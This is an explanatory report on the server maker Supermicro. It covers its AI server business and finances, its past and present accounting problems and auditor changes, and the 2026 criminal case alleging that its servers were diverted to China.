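# Supermicro: its AI servers, the China smuggling cases and the scrutiny of its accounts

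## What does Supermicro sell, and when do its servers need an export licence?

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a San Jose, California, company that builds servers for data centres. It earns most of its revenue from servers built around graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from the chip designer Nvidia. Its auditor resigned in October 2024, citing concerns about its governance and controls. On 19 March 2026 Supermicro announced that federal prosecutors in New York had unsealed an indictment of three people associated with it, including a co-founder, over an alleged conspiracy to violate export controls. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

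Charles Liang founded Supermicro in 1993 with his wife, Sara Liu, and Wally Liaw. It started with five people, and one of its early products was a dual-processor server motherboard. It listed on Nasdaq in 2007. Nasdaq formally delisted its shares in March 2019, after the company had fallen far behind with its financial reports, and later readmitted them. Liang is still president, chief executive and chairman, and Liu is a senior vice president and board member. Liaw left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021, rejoined the board in December 2023 and resigned from it the day after the indictment became public.

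### What the company adds to Nvidia's chips

An AI server is a data-centre computer with several GPUs, used to train and run AI models. Supermicro buys the GPUs, mostly from Nvidia and some from AMD, and designs much of the hardware around them: the boards that carry the chips, the metal chassis, the power supplies and the cooling. Its staff assemble the servers, mount them in racks (cabinets of many servers wired together), install software and test the complete system before it ships. According to Supermicro's *2025 Form 10K* (2025), its annual report for the year to June 2025, more than half of its 6,238 employees worked in research and development.

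Cooling has become a large part of Supermicro's work. GPUs packed this closely give off more heat than fans can easily remove, so the company fits metal plates to the chips and pumps liquid through them, using its own distribution units to regulate the flow. Liang told analysts in August 2026 that most of Supermicro's production lines for liquid-cooled racks could handle 250-kilowatt racks, according to the *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company now also sells nearly everything else an AI data centre needs, including network switches, management software and repairs, under the name Data Center Building Block Solutions.

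Supermicro competes with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta, which can put the same GPUs into their own servers. That leaves few ways to stand out, and Supermicro has chosen speed. Its engineers reuse boards, chassis and power supplies across many models and work with Nvidia before a chip comes out, so a new server can be ready at about the same time as the chip. Speed matters because a customer who has already paid for a building and a power connection loses money every week without working machines.

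This strategy leaves Supermicro with a thin gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods. The margin fell from 13.8% in fiscal 2024 to 11.1% in fiscal 2025, mainly because the company cut prices to win market share, according to marketinference.pages.dev (2025), a summary of the annual report. (Supermicro's fiscal year ends on 30 June.) Liang explained on the August call that margins on GPU servers sold in high volume are "usually much lower" than on ordinary servers and storage.

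### Growth, and who pays for it

Supermicro's sales were $7.1 billion in fiscal 2023, about $15.0 billion in 2024 and $22.0 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2026, Supermicro (2026) reported sales of $39.06 billion and a gross margin of 10.8%. In the quarter to September 2026 alone, sales were $19.9 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That is nearly three times the sales for all of fiscal 2023. About $2.3 billion of the quarter's sales came from deliveries that customers should have received earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*. Without them, sales would have been $17.6 billion.

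The last five quarters, put together from that filing, the August release and earlier releases by Supermicro (2025) and Supermicro (2026), give a better idea of how uneven the business is:

| Quarter ending | Net sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 9.3% |
| December 2025 | $12.7 billion | 6.3% |
| March 2026 | $10.2 billion | 9.9% |
| June 2026 | $11.1 billion | 17.5% |
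| September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 12.7% |

The jump in margin in the June quarter mostly reflected a change in the mix of sales rather than a breakthrough. Several large AI contracts slipped into later quarters, AI products fell from over 80% of revenue to about 60%, and higher-margin orders for ordinary servers made up a larger share of the remaining sales. David Weigand, then the chief financial officer, attributed about three quarters of the improvement to the mix of customers and products, and the rest to lower tariff costs and smaller inventory write-downs.

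Cash is the other weak point, because Supermicro has to pay for GPUs before its customers pay for servers. In fiscal 2026 its operations used $6.8 billion, although it reported a profit of $2.2 billion. Most of the difference was tied up in inventory or unpaid customer invoices. The company raised $5.6 billion from investors in June 2026, largely to buy parts for new orders. Operations used another $434 million in the September quarter. In *Supermicro's record AI server sales put margins and cash conversion in focus*, Hsiao (2026) treats it as an open question how much of the growth will turn into lasting profit and cash.

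Supermicro depends heavily on Nvidia. Most of the AI products that Liang listed for analysts in August carry Nvidia chips, and Supermicro warns investors that it relies on a limited number of suppliers for certain components. If Nvidia ships it fewer GPUs, Supermicro sells fewer servers, however good its boards and cooling are.

Supermicro also depends on a few buyers. Four customers each accounted for at least a tenth of sales in fiscal 2025, up from none in fiscal 2023. In the December 2025 quarter, one data-centre customer accounted for 63% of revenue, according to the *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Over all of fiscal 2026, the largest customer's share was 28%, and nine customers spent more than $1 billion each. The best-known project for a large buyer is Colossus, the supercomputer in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days. Supermicro was to supply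 half of its servers and Dell the other half.

### The accounting terms

Investors get these figures from company filings and press releases, and the dispute over Supermicro's accounts is about how far they can trust them. A 10-K is the audited annual report that a company listed in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. Quarterly press releases are less reliable. When Supermicro published its fiscal 2026 results in August, it cautioned that its auditor had not yet examined them and that a board review of export transactions could still change them.

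Internal controls are the procedures and system safeguards meant to keep financial reports correct, such as a rule that the person who books a sale cannot also approve it. A material weakness is a flaw in those controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed, whether or not such an error exists. An auditor who finds the controls ineffective issues an adverse opinion on them, but can still give the accounts a clean opinion. A related party is a business tied to a company's managers or their families, such as Supermicro's suppliers Ablecom and Compuware. The company must disclose its dealings with related parties because the two sides might not bargain as strangers would.

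### Which servers need a licence

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Whether a server needs a licence depends on its chips, its destination and who will use it.

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for sending certain advanced GPUs, and computers that contain them, to China, including Hong Kong. It said it feared China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The rules covered Supermicro's servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. In November 2023 BIS extended them to more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to buyers that had their headquarters or a parent company based in a restricted country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by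 ordering through a subsidiary abroad.

Throughout 2024 and 2025, a server with H100 chips, or the newer H200 or B200, needed a licence for export to China, but the same server could go to a local company in much of Southeast Asia without one. This difference makes diversion worthwhile. In diversion, a seller or buyer avoids the licence requirement by declaring a permitted destination or user and sending the goods to a different one.

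In January 2025 the government tried to narrow the gap with a rule that required authorisation to export the most advanced computing products anywhere in the world, with exceptions, and capped how many could go to many countries. Its main provisions were to apply from 13 May 2025. That month the Commerce Department said it would rescind and replace the rule, and stopped enforcing parts of it. The older restrictions on China stayed in place. In January 2026 BIS relaxed one of them by judging applications to sell China chips about as powerful as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Exporters still needed a licence, and the change did not cover the more powerful B200 or legalise unlicensed shipments made in 2024 or 2025.

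Supermicro can still do some business in China. These rules do not cover servers without advanced chips, and the company's 10-K for fiscal 2025 listed a sales office and a joint venture in the country.

### Who checks the end user

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders a few hundred AI servers, either directly from Supermicro or through a distributor or reseller. Supermicro sells to over 1,000 customers in more than 100 countries, and to thousands more through its resellers. Supermicro has to make the first check itself. It must compare the names on the order with the government's lists of restricted parties, ask who the end user is (the party that will actually operate the machines, rather than the buyer on paper) and decide whether the sale needs a licence. If it concludes that none is needed, no official has to approve the sale beforehand.

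Supermicro then needs GPUs for the order. When they are scarce, how soon it can build depends on its allocation from Nvidia. It assembles most of its systems in San Jose and others in Taiwan, Malaysia and the Netherlands, with parts from contractors. (In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese subcontractors had planted spy chips on Supermicro's boards. Supermicro and the companies named as victims denied it.) The finished servers may ship directly from California or through a site such as Taiwan, and the customer takes delivery at a warehouse or data centre.

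After delivery, Supermicro's compliance staff can audit a customer on site to check that the servers are where they should be. BIS can also send an officer to inspect them, which it calls a post-shipment verification. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, mentions two company audits and one BIS visit in the case against Liaw, during a period when prosecutors say the server sales totalled $2.5 billion.

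An inspector can count servers and read serial numbers, which is some evidence that the goods arrived, but the servers can be moved a week later. A label also doesn't prove that the box contains a working GPU. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two others exploited these weaknesses in inspections.

### The Iran case

Supermicro's one export conviction involved much more basic equipment. Between September 2001 and March 2003 the company sold servers, motherboards and computer chassis that ended up in Iran, which was under a US embargo then and still is. Gerut reconstructed the sales from court records and the BIS charging document. Six shipments went from the United States to the United Arab Emirates, where a distributor in Dubai passed them on. Supermicro lacked the licences it needed from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. BIS said that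 the company's senior director of strategic sales knew of the embargo or had reason to know, and that the company wrongly stated on its export declarations that it needed no licence.

Supermicro learned of the federal investigation in 2004 and set up an export-control programme that year, before the government brought formal charges. In September 2006 it pleaded guilty in federal court and paid a $150,000 fine. It also paid $125,400 to settle 12 charges by BIS and $179,327 to settle with the Treasury, which noted that the company had not come forward voluntarily. The three payments totalled about $455,000. In its sentencing memo, the government called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". None of the three founders was a defendant, and a Supermicro representative declined to discuss the case with Gerut.

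Gerut sees the same pattern in the 2026 charges: a buyer in a country where the sale is legal, a hidden customer behind it, and an onward shipment to the forbidden market. The routes are similar, and Supermicro had known since at least 2006 how a distributor in a third country can defeat an embargo, so it is reasonable to ask how good its later checks were. But the 2006 case is poor evidence of who knew what two decades later. The company was the defendant in 2006 and admitted the offence, whereas the 2026 defendants are three individuals, and Supermicro says it is cooperating with the authorities.

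## Why did Supermicro's auditor resign, and what have later audits found?

Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's four largest accounting firms, resigned in October 2024 because it no longer trusted what it was told by Supermicro's managers and its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and deal with the auditor. EY did not say it had found false figures. Its replacement, BDO, has since given the accounts clean opinions but has found serious faults in the controls behind them. These events alarmed investors partly because Supermicro had already been through one accounting scandal.

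### The scandal of 2017 to 2020

In August 2017 Supermicro announced that it could not file its 10-K on time, and its audit committee began to investigate. According to Supermicro (2020), the company filed that report on 17 May 2019, nearly two years late, with corrections to its earlier figures. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares in August 2018, formally delisted them months later, and readmitted the company in January 2020.

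In August 2020 the SEC charged Supermicro and its former chief financial officer, Howard Hideshima, with booking revenue too early and understating expenses over at least three years. Executives had pushed staff to maximise sales at the end of each quarter, according to the SEC (2020). The company then counted sales of goods still in warehouses, goods shipped before the customer agreed to take them, and goods assembled incorrectly.

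Booking sales early can make a company look bigger to investors than it is. Suppose Supermicro sells $100 million of servers a quarter, and a customer is due to receive a $10 million order on 8 July. On 29 June, the day before the fiscal year ends, staff move the servers to a warehouse and book the sale, so the company reports $110 million for the June quarter. The order is real and the customer will pay for it, but the September quarter starts $10 million short. To report $110 million again, staff have to pull $20 million forward from the December quarter, and $30 million the quarter after that. When they stop, reported sales fall sharply even though customers are buying as much as before.

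The SEC also found that Supermicro had misused a fund meant to reimburse customers for joint marketing. The company drew on it for unrelated costs, including Christmas gifts and storage, which kept those costs out of its reported expenses.

Supermicro paid a $17.5 million penalty. Hideshima paid more than $300,000 in gains and interest, plus a $50,000 penalty. The SEC did not accuse Charles Liang of misconduct, but he had to repay the company $2.1 million he had made on its shares while the accounts were wrong. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

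Several executives had left by then. Hideshima resigned in January 2018 together with Wally Liaw, who ran international sales, and Phidias Chou, who ran worldwide sales. Salim Fedel, a vice president of sales, left in March. The SEC did not charge Liaw, Chou or Fedel.

Much of what is known about their return comes from *Super Micro*, a 2024 report by Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor who profits if a share price falls). Supermicro rehired Fedel in October 2020, within three months of the settlement. Liaw returned as a consultant, became a senior vice president again and then rejoined the board. In April 2024 a Taiwanese university described Chou, who had attended a meeting there with Liang, as Supermicro's "deputy CEO", though he appears as a consultant in another account of the meeting. Hideshima became a consultant in May 2023 to Ablecom, a supplier that Liang's brother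 runs.

A former executive told Hindenburg that Liaw seemed to have been behind one of the worse practices, leaving loaded trucks in a parking lot for days. This account is one anonymous person's understanding of an internal investigation, and the SEC's announcement does not mention Liaw. But he was a senior sales executive while the company was booking sales too early, and Supermicro gave him back a management job and a vote on the board.

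### What Hindenburg alleged

Hindenburg published its report on 27 August 2024, after three months of interviews and searches through court, company and customs records. Hindenburg disclosed that it had bet against Supermicro's shares, so it stood to gain if investors believed the report. Most of the interviewees were anonymous, which makes their claims harder to judge than the documents, which other people can look up.

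Hindenburg alleged that Supermicro had resumed its earlier improper revenue practices. It first cited an April 2024 lawsuit by Bob Luong, Supermicro's former head of global services. Luong alleged that the company had booked sales of equipment that was faulty or that it could not yet deliver and install. He also alleged that it put him on leave and then fired him after he complained. A former salesperson described asking distributors to forecast orders they might not want, sending part of the goods before the quarter ended and finding an excuse later for the rest. Two customers also described trouble with deliveries near the end of a quarter. At one, Crusoe, about 40% of the cards in an order of 1,000 GPUs failed at first.

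This is suggestive but falls well short of proof. A bad delivery in March still counts as a March sale if the customer accepted it under the contract. Hindenburg had neither the contracts nor the ledger entries, and it gave no estimate of how much revenue Supermicro had booked wrongly since 2020.

The claims about suppliers are better supported, because many of the figures come from Supermicro's own filings. The company paid $983 million over three years to Ablecom and Compuware, two Taiwanese related parties, or about 7% of its total cost of sales. Liang's brother Steve runs Ablecom, and another brother, Bill, runs Compuware. Liang and his wife own 10.5% of Ablecom, and a sibling of Liaw owns 11.7%. In 2023 Ablecom made about 92% of Supermicro's server chassis.

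Supermicro also sells components to Ablecom and Compuware, which assemble them into chassis, power supplies and other parts that Supermicro buys back. If the brothers charge too little, Supermicro's profit margin looks better than it is, and if they charge too much, money passes from Supermicro's shareholders to the Liang family. Supermicro warned investors about this conflict of interest. The two firms do not publish their accounts, so Hindenburg could not show that the prices were too low or too high. It found that more than 99% of both firms' recorded exports to the United States went to Supermicro.

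Hindenburg also named family businesses that it said Supermicro should have disclosed. The main two, owned by a third brother, James Liang, make server parts and advertised jobs at Supermicro's technology park in Taiwan. A former sales director called one of them, Aeon, a supplier. Supermicro had to tell investors if it bought significant amounts from these companies, but Hindenburg produced no invoices or payment records.

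Hindenburg's last major charge concerned Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States in effect banned exports of most such equipment to Russia, and Supermicro said it had stopped selling there. Hindenburg searched a commercial database of customs records and found that about $210 million of Supermicro products entered Russia between the invasion and June 2024, compared with $60.7 million in the slightly shorter period from January 2020 to the invasion. At least 46 of the companies that handled the post-invasion shipments were on US sanctions lists or watchlists by the time of the report.

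One example was Niagara Computers, a Moscow distributor that had sold Supermicro products since at least 1999. Supermicro stopped shipping to it directly when the war began. A small California company with an office less than two miles from Supermicro's headquarters then sent Niagara $5.8 million of Supermicro equipment. The California company's finance chief confirmed to Hindenburg that it and Niagara had the same chief executive. Newly created Turkish companies later took over the trade, and the US government sanctioned the largest of them in June 2024.

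These records are good evidence that Supermicro's products kept reaching Russia, but much weaker evidence that Supermicro arranged it, since Hindenburg conceded that the direct exports appeared to have ended. The few records that identified chips generally listed older Intel and AMD models, so this trade was different from the trade in Nvidia's best GPUs. The report does support a complaint about Supermicro's screening, because a compliance officer who checked the buyers should have had questions about a Russian customer's nearby sister company.

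Supermicro first responded that it would not comment "on rumors and speculation", according to Newsday. The next day it said its 10-K for fiscal 2024 would be late because management needed more time to assess the company's internal controls. The shares fell by about a quarter that morning, ABC News reported in *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*.

### EY's letter

Supermicro hired EY in March 2023, and fiscal 2024 was the first year that the firm audited. In late July 2024, a month before the short seller Hindenburg published its report, EY told the audit committee that it had concerns about the company's governance, transparency and internal controls over financial reporting. The board responded by setting up a special committee to review those concerns.

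During that review, EY received further information and began to question whether the company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values", according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. EY also questioned whether the board could oversee the company independently of Liang. It resigned on 24 October, with the audit unfinished.

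In its letter, EY said it could no longer trust what managers and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with" the accounts Supermicro's managers had drawn up. When Supermicro disclosed the letter on 30 October, its shares fell by about 33%.

An auditor tests only a sample of a company's records and relies partly on written assurances from managers, for example that they have disclosed all side agreements and all dealings with relatives. An auditor that disagrees with a figure can ask for a correction or qualify its opinion, but if it stops believing the assurances, more testing may not help, because it cannot know what the managers have left out. In its resignation letter, EY said it could no longer rely on assurances from Supermicro's managers or from its audit committee, to which an auditor would normally take its doubts about managers. This was unusual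 even among resignations. Auditors and clients usually part quietly between audits, and Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called it an "extraordinary step" for the firm to fire its client.

The letter is limited as evidence because EY cited only "information that has recently come to our attention" and did not say what it was. Supermicro said it did not expect to restate its quarterly reports for fiscal 2024, according to TipRanks.

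### A special committee of one

The special committee's only member was Susie Giordano, then the newest director. Lawyers from Cooley and forensic accountants from Secretariat Advisors did most of the detailed work. They looked at the return of employees who had left in 2018, at how Supermicro booked sales around the end of a quarter, and at its controls against diversion, according to Fortune (2026).

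On 2 December 2024 Supermicro announced that the review had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. The reviewing committee also concluded that the audit committee had acted independently and that the facts examined did not support EY's reasons for resigning. The reviewing committee still recommended new finance and legal leaders, as Wollman and Ford reported in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* (2024).

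The committee mainly criticised David Weigand, who was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer. It accepted the decision to rehire people from the earlier scandal as a reasonable business judgement, but found that the company had not always set or kept to limits on their work. According to CFO Dive, Supermicro had also signed a consulting agreement in June 2024 with the finance chief who resigned after the 2017 investigation, without telling EY beforehand. EY raised its concerns only weeks later. There is no public evidence that the agreement prompted them, but an auditor would want to know that such a person was coming back. The company later ended the agreement.

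Supermicro promoted its vice president of finance, Kenneth Cheung, to a new post of chief accounting officer and said it would hire a chief compliance officer and a general counsel. But Weigand was still chief financial officer in August 2026, 20 months after the committee recommended replacing him, as Gerut (2026) noted in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

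The evidence on the review's independence is mixed. Giordano was new, so she had no part in the rehiring decisions and no earlier judgements of her own to defend. She had outside lawyers and accountants, and she blamed a senior executive by name, which a director who only wanted to please management would probably have avoided. But she was the committee's only member, so no colleague on it could challenge her conclusions, and she reported to a board that included Liang, his wife and Liaw. The committee was also judging EY's complaint that this same board was not independent enough.

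The export part of the review covered 11 transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Prosecutors allege that Liaw was running a smuggling scheme at the time. If they are right, the review missed it. An honest review could have done so, since a sample of 11 can easily miss a scheme whose members are forging the paperwork. But that also means the clean result was weak evidence about Supermicro's exports in general, even at the time.

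### What BDO found

Supermicro hired BDO, a large international accounting firm outside the four largest, in November 2024. It also gave Nasdaq a plan for catching up on its filings, because it was again in danger of losing its listing. A JPMorgan analyst asked at the time whether BDO would accept the special committee's findings or carry out its own review, according to Moomoo.

In February 2025 Supermicro filed its overdue 10-K for fiscal 2024. BDO gave the accounts a clean opinion, and the company did not restate earlier ones. This was a much better outcome than in 2019, when the late report corrected several years of figures. It is also the best evidence against the idea that Supermicro's reported growth was largely invented, because BDO knew why its predecessor had left and what Hindenburg had alleged, and so had good reason to be careful before signing.

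The clean opinion, though, means only that the auditor judged the year's figures to be right in all significant respects. If staff moved a sale from October into September, the quarterly figures would be wrong but the year's total would not change, and auditors check quarterly reports much less thoroughly. A clean opinion also doesn't mean that Ablecom's prices were fair to Supermicro's shareholders.

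BDO also gave an adverse opinion on the internal controls, and gave another for fiscal 2025. An auditor can still approve the accounts in such cases, but it has to check more transactions directly instead of relying on the company's own checks. One fault was in how duties were divided among staff. Supermicro has been rebuilding the software that records its orders, stock and payments, and adding checks on related-party dealings when it closes its books.

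By 31 March 2026 the company still had not fixed the weaknesses. It reported "significant progress", but said the new controls had to run long enough to be tested. Nicole Wright, an accounting professor at James Madison University and a former auditor, told CFO Dive that it was "pretty surprising" for such a problem to last more than a year. Francine McKenna, who writes about accounting, cited the size of the software project and staff turnover as causes, but expected the work to "linger and languish" until a strong leader took charge.

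Both explanations are plausible for a company whose sales grew more than fivefold in three years. Rapid growth makes old systems fail and makes each failure more expensive. An error of 1% in the December 2025 quarter's sales would come to $127 million.

Wright correctly doubted that Supermicro would finish by the end of June. In the fiscal 2026 10-K, filed in August 2026, BDO again gave the accounts a clean opinion, so the results Supermicro first published unaudited have now been audited. BDO reportedly gave the controls a third adverse opinion in a row, with the material weakness still unfixed. The board's separate investigation of export sales, which ended that month, also reported no evidence that earlier accounts were unreliable.

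### The subpoenas and lawsuits

After Hindenburg's report, the *Wall Street Journal* and others reported that the Justice Department had begun to look into Supermicro. The company later disclosed that the department and the SEC had subpoenaed documents from it in late 2024. It is unclear how far those inquiries have gone.

Two newer subpoenas concern exports. The SEC has asked for documents about Supermicro's customers, including the one at the centre of the Liaw case, and in June 2026 a federal grand jury in New York demanded documents about Liaw and his co-defendants. The SEC's request could still raise questions about the accounts, because a company that misdescribes who buys its servers may also mislead investors about where its revenue comes from. The SEC has not publicly accused Supermicro of that.

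Shareholders first sued after the accounting allegations and the late 10-K in 2024, and the current status of those suits is unclear. More sued after the indictment, when the shares fell by a third in one day, to $20.53 on 20 March 2026. In the newer suits, investors claim that Supermicro made false or misleading statements about its business and hid important facts. To win damages, they would have to show that the company misled them, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused their losses.

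## How does the US government say Supermicro's servers were diverted to China?

Prosecutors in New York say Wally Liaw and two other men used a company in Southeast Asia to get Supermicro's AI servers to buyers in China without export licences. They also say the men deceived Supermicro's compliance staff. One of the three, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

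### The defendants and the charges

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, and agents arrested Liaw and Sun the same day. Liaw, 71, sat on Supermicro's board and was its senior vice president of business development. Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office according to prosecutors, and a sales manager according to the company. Prosecutors listed him as a fugitive.

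Each man faced the same three charges, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Conspiring to violate the Export Controls Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

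Because these are conspiracy charges, prosecutors have to show that Liaw knowingly agreed with someone else to break the law, but not that he handled a server or forged a document himself. The payments allegedly passed through banks in New York, which helps explain why prosecutors there brought a case against men from California and Taiwan.

### The alleged route

According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro. Company-1 placed the orders as if it were going to use the machines itself.

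Supermicro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they were sent on to China. The indictment refers to servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Exporting them to China required a licence, and prosecutors say that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had one.

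Until the last leg, the shipments could look like ordinary sales to a customer in a country where no licence was needed, so the case depends heavily on what each defendant knew about where the servers were going.

Supermicro had to approve the orders internally. Prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents and sent false messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. They allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss with each other and the brokers how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme.

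Prosecutors say the defendants tried to satisfy inspectors by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's products, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing machines that had already gone to China. Supermicro's own auditors inspected one such warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

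Surveillance cameras recorded this work, and prosecutors published stills, identifying the two people in them as Sun and the broker. The stills are therefore strong evidence against Sun but do little to implicate Liaw. The messages are likely to matter much more in Liaw's case.

### What the $2.5 billion covers

According to prosecutors, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "massive quantities" reached China over the whole scheme, but their announcement gives no total. News reports often say that the defendants conspired to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers, but that figure is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in those two years.

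The number of machines involved is also unclear. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official who spoke of "hundreds of servers". If he meant fewer than 1,000, a total of $2.5 billion would mean more than $2.5 million per server, so he was probably not describing everything that Company-1 bought. The New York office's version quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities".

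Supermicro's annual sales are only a rough guide to how much Company-1 mattered to it, because the company's fiscal years do not match the calendar years prosecutors used. Sales were about $37 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined, which ran from July 2023 to June 2025. That includes six months before the prosecutors' period and leaves out the last six months of it.

Adding up quarterly sales gives a better match. A shareholder lawsuit, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), gives sales of $3.85 billion for the March 2024 quarter and $5.31 billion for the June quarter. Adding fiscal 2025 and the two quarters after it brings sales for calendar 2024 and 2025 to about $49 billion, so Company-1's purchases were about 5% of the total.

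Even this share probably understates Company-1's importance while it was buying, because it counts Supermicro's sales in the December quarter. BIS had asked in August 2025 for all shipments to Company-1 to stop, and Supermicro's sales then more than doubled in that quarter. Without it, the share is about 7%. Sales to Company-1 were too small to explain Supermicro's growth, but large enough that Supermicro's managers should have known who the customer was.

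The $510 million worth of servers, equal to about a tenth of Supermicro's average quarterly sales in the first half of 2025, allegedly went to China within about three weeks. Those weeks ended just as the January 2025 rule on AI chip exports was due to make sales to much of Southeast Asia harder, though the government dropped the rule at the last moment. A rush to beat the deadline would explain the timing.

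### Who is Company-1?

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON Corp., a little-known company in Bangkok, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers for the servers.

Import records also support the identification of OBON as Company-1. OBON's purchases of goods under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1, and rose sharply in April and May 2025, when the alleged rush took place. But the records only cover goods entering Thailand, so they cannot show that the goods later went to China.

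There is much less evidence about Alibaba. The company denied any involvement, saying it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. US authorities have not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing.

In 2024 OBON announced a small data centre in Bangkok to launch Siam AI, a cloud company that became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, who had previously run OBON, said he had left it and that Siam AI was not involved in any smuggling. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON was one of several companies that supplied it with AI servers in Thailand. If OBON is Company-1 and some of those servers came from Supermicro, part of the $2.5 billion worth of servers may have stayed in Thailand legally.

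### The pleas

Liaw pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. Sun pleaded not guilty at the same hearing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. The court released Liaw on a $5 million bond.

Judge Edgardo Ramos was originally due to start the trial on 2 November. At a hearing in June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the documents could help the defence. The court then moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, Gerut reported.

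Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026 and admitted four counts, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Three match the March charges, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The indictment had already accused him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December inspection.

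Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang had still not appeared in court by October. Bloomberg had reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty. The two reports are hard to reconcile, since defendants normally enter a plea in court.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that the whole scheme was a misunderstanding about paperwork. He has admitted conspiring to break export controls, so at least one other person must have been involved, though not necessarily Liaw. Sun also worked with brokers and people at Company-1, and he could have conspired with them even if Liaw believed the servers were staying in Southeast Asia.

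American judges generally tell jurors not to treat one defendant's guilty plea as evidence that another is guilty, so despite Sun's plea, prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and agreed to. The plea also does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

Sun could matter more as a witness. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, he pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, but it is not public whether he promised to cooperate. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Courts often sentence cooperating defendants after they testify, but the date is only weak evidence that Sun is cooperating. If he testifies, Liaw's lawyers can argue that he is blaming their client to get a shorter sentence.

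### What did Supermicro know?

Five days after the arrests, CEO Charles Liang wrote to customers and partners that Supermicro appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes orchestrated by these individuals". He said they had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Liang, 2026, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*).

The indictment supports much of this. Supermicro's compliance staff became concerned about Company-1 after it brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the June 2024 quarter. They audited the customer and paused shipments that October, paused them again briefly in April 2025, and ordered another review that summer. The defendants would have had little reason to fill warehouses with dummy servers to show the compliance team if the whole team had known about the scheme.

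But the staff also let the shipments resume. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to Nonpro Archive. Company-1 allegedly paid to entertain one of Supermicro's auditors off-site during the August 2025 visit. Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and that hold was still in force when prosecutors brought the charges.

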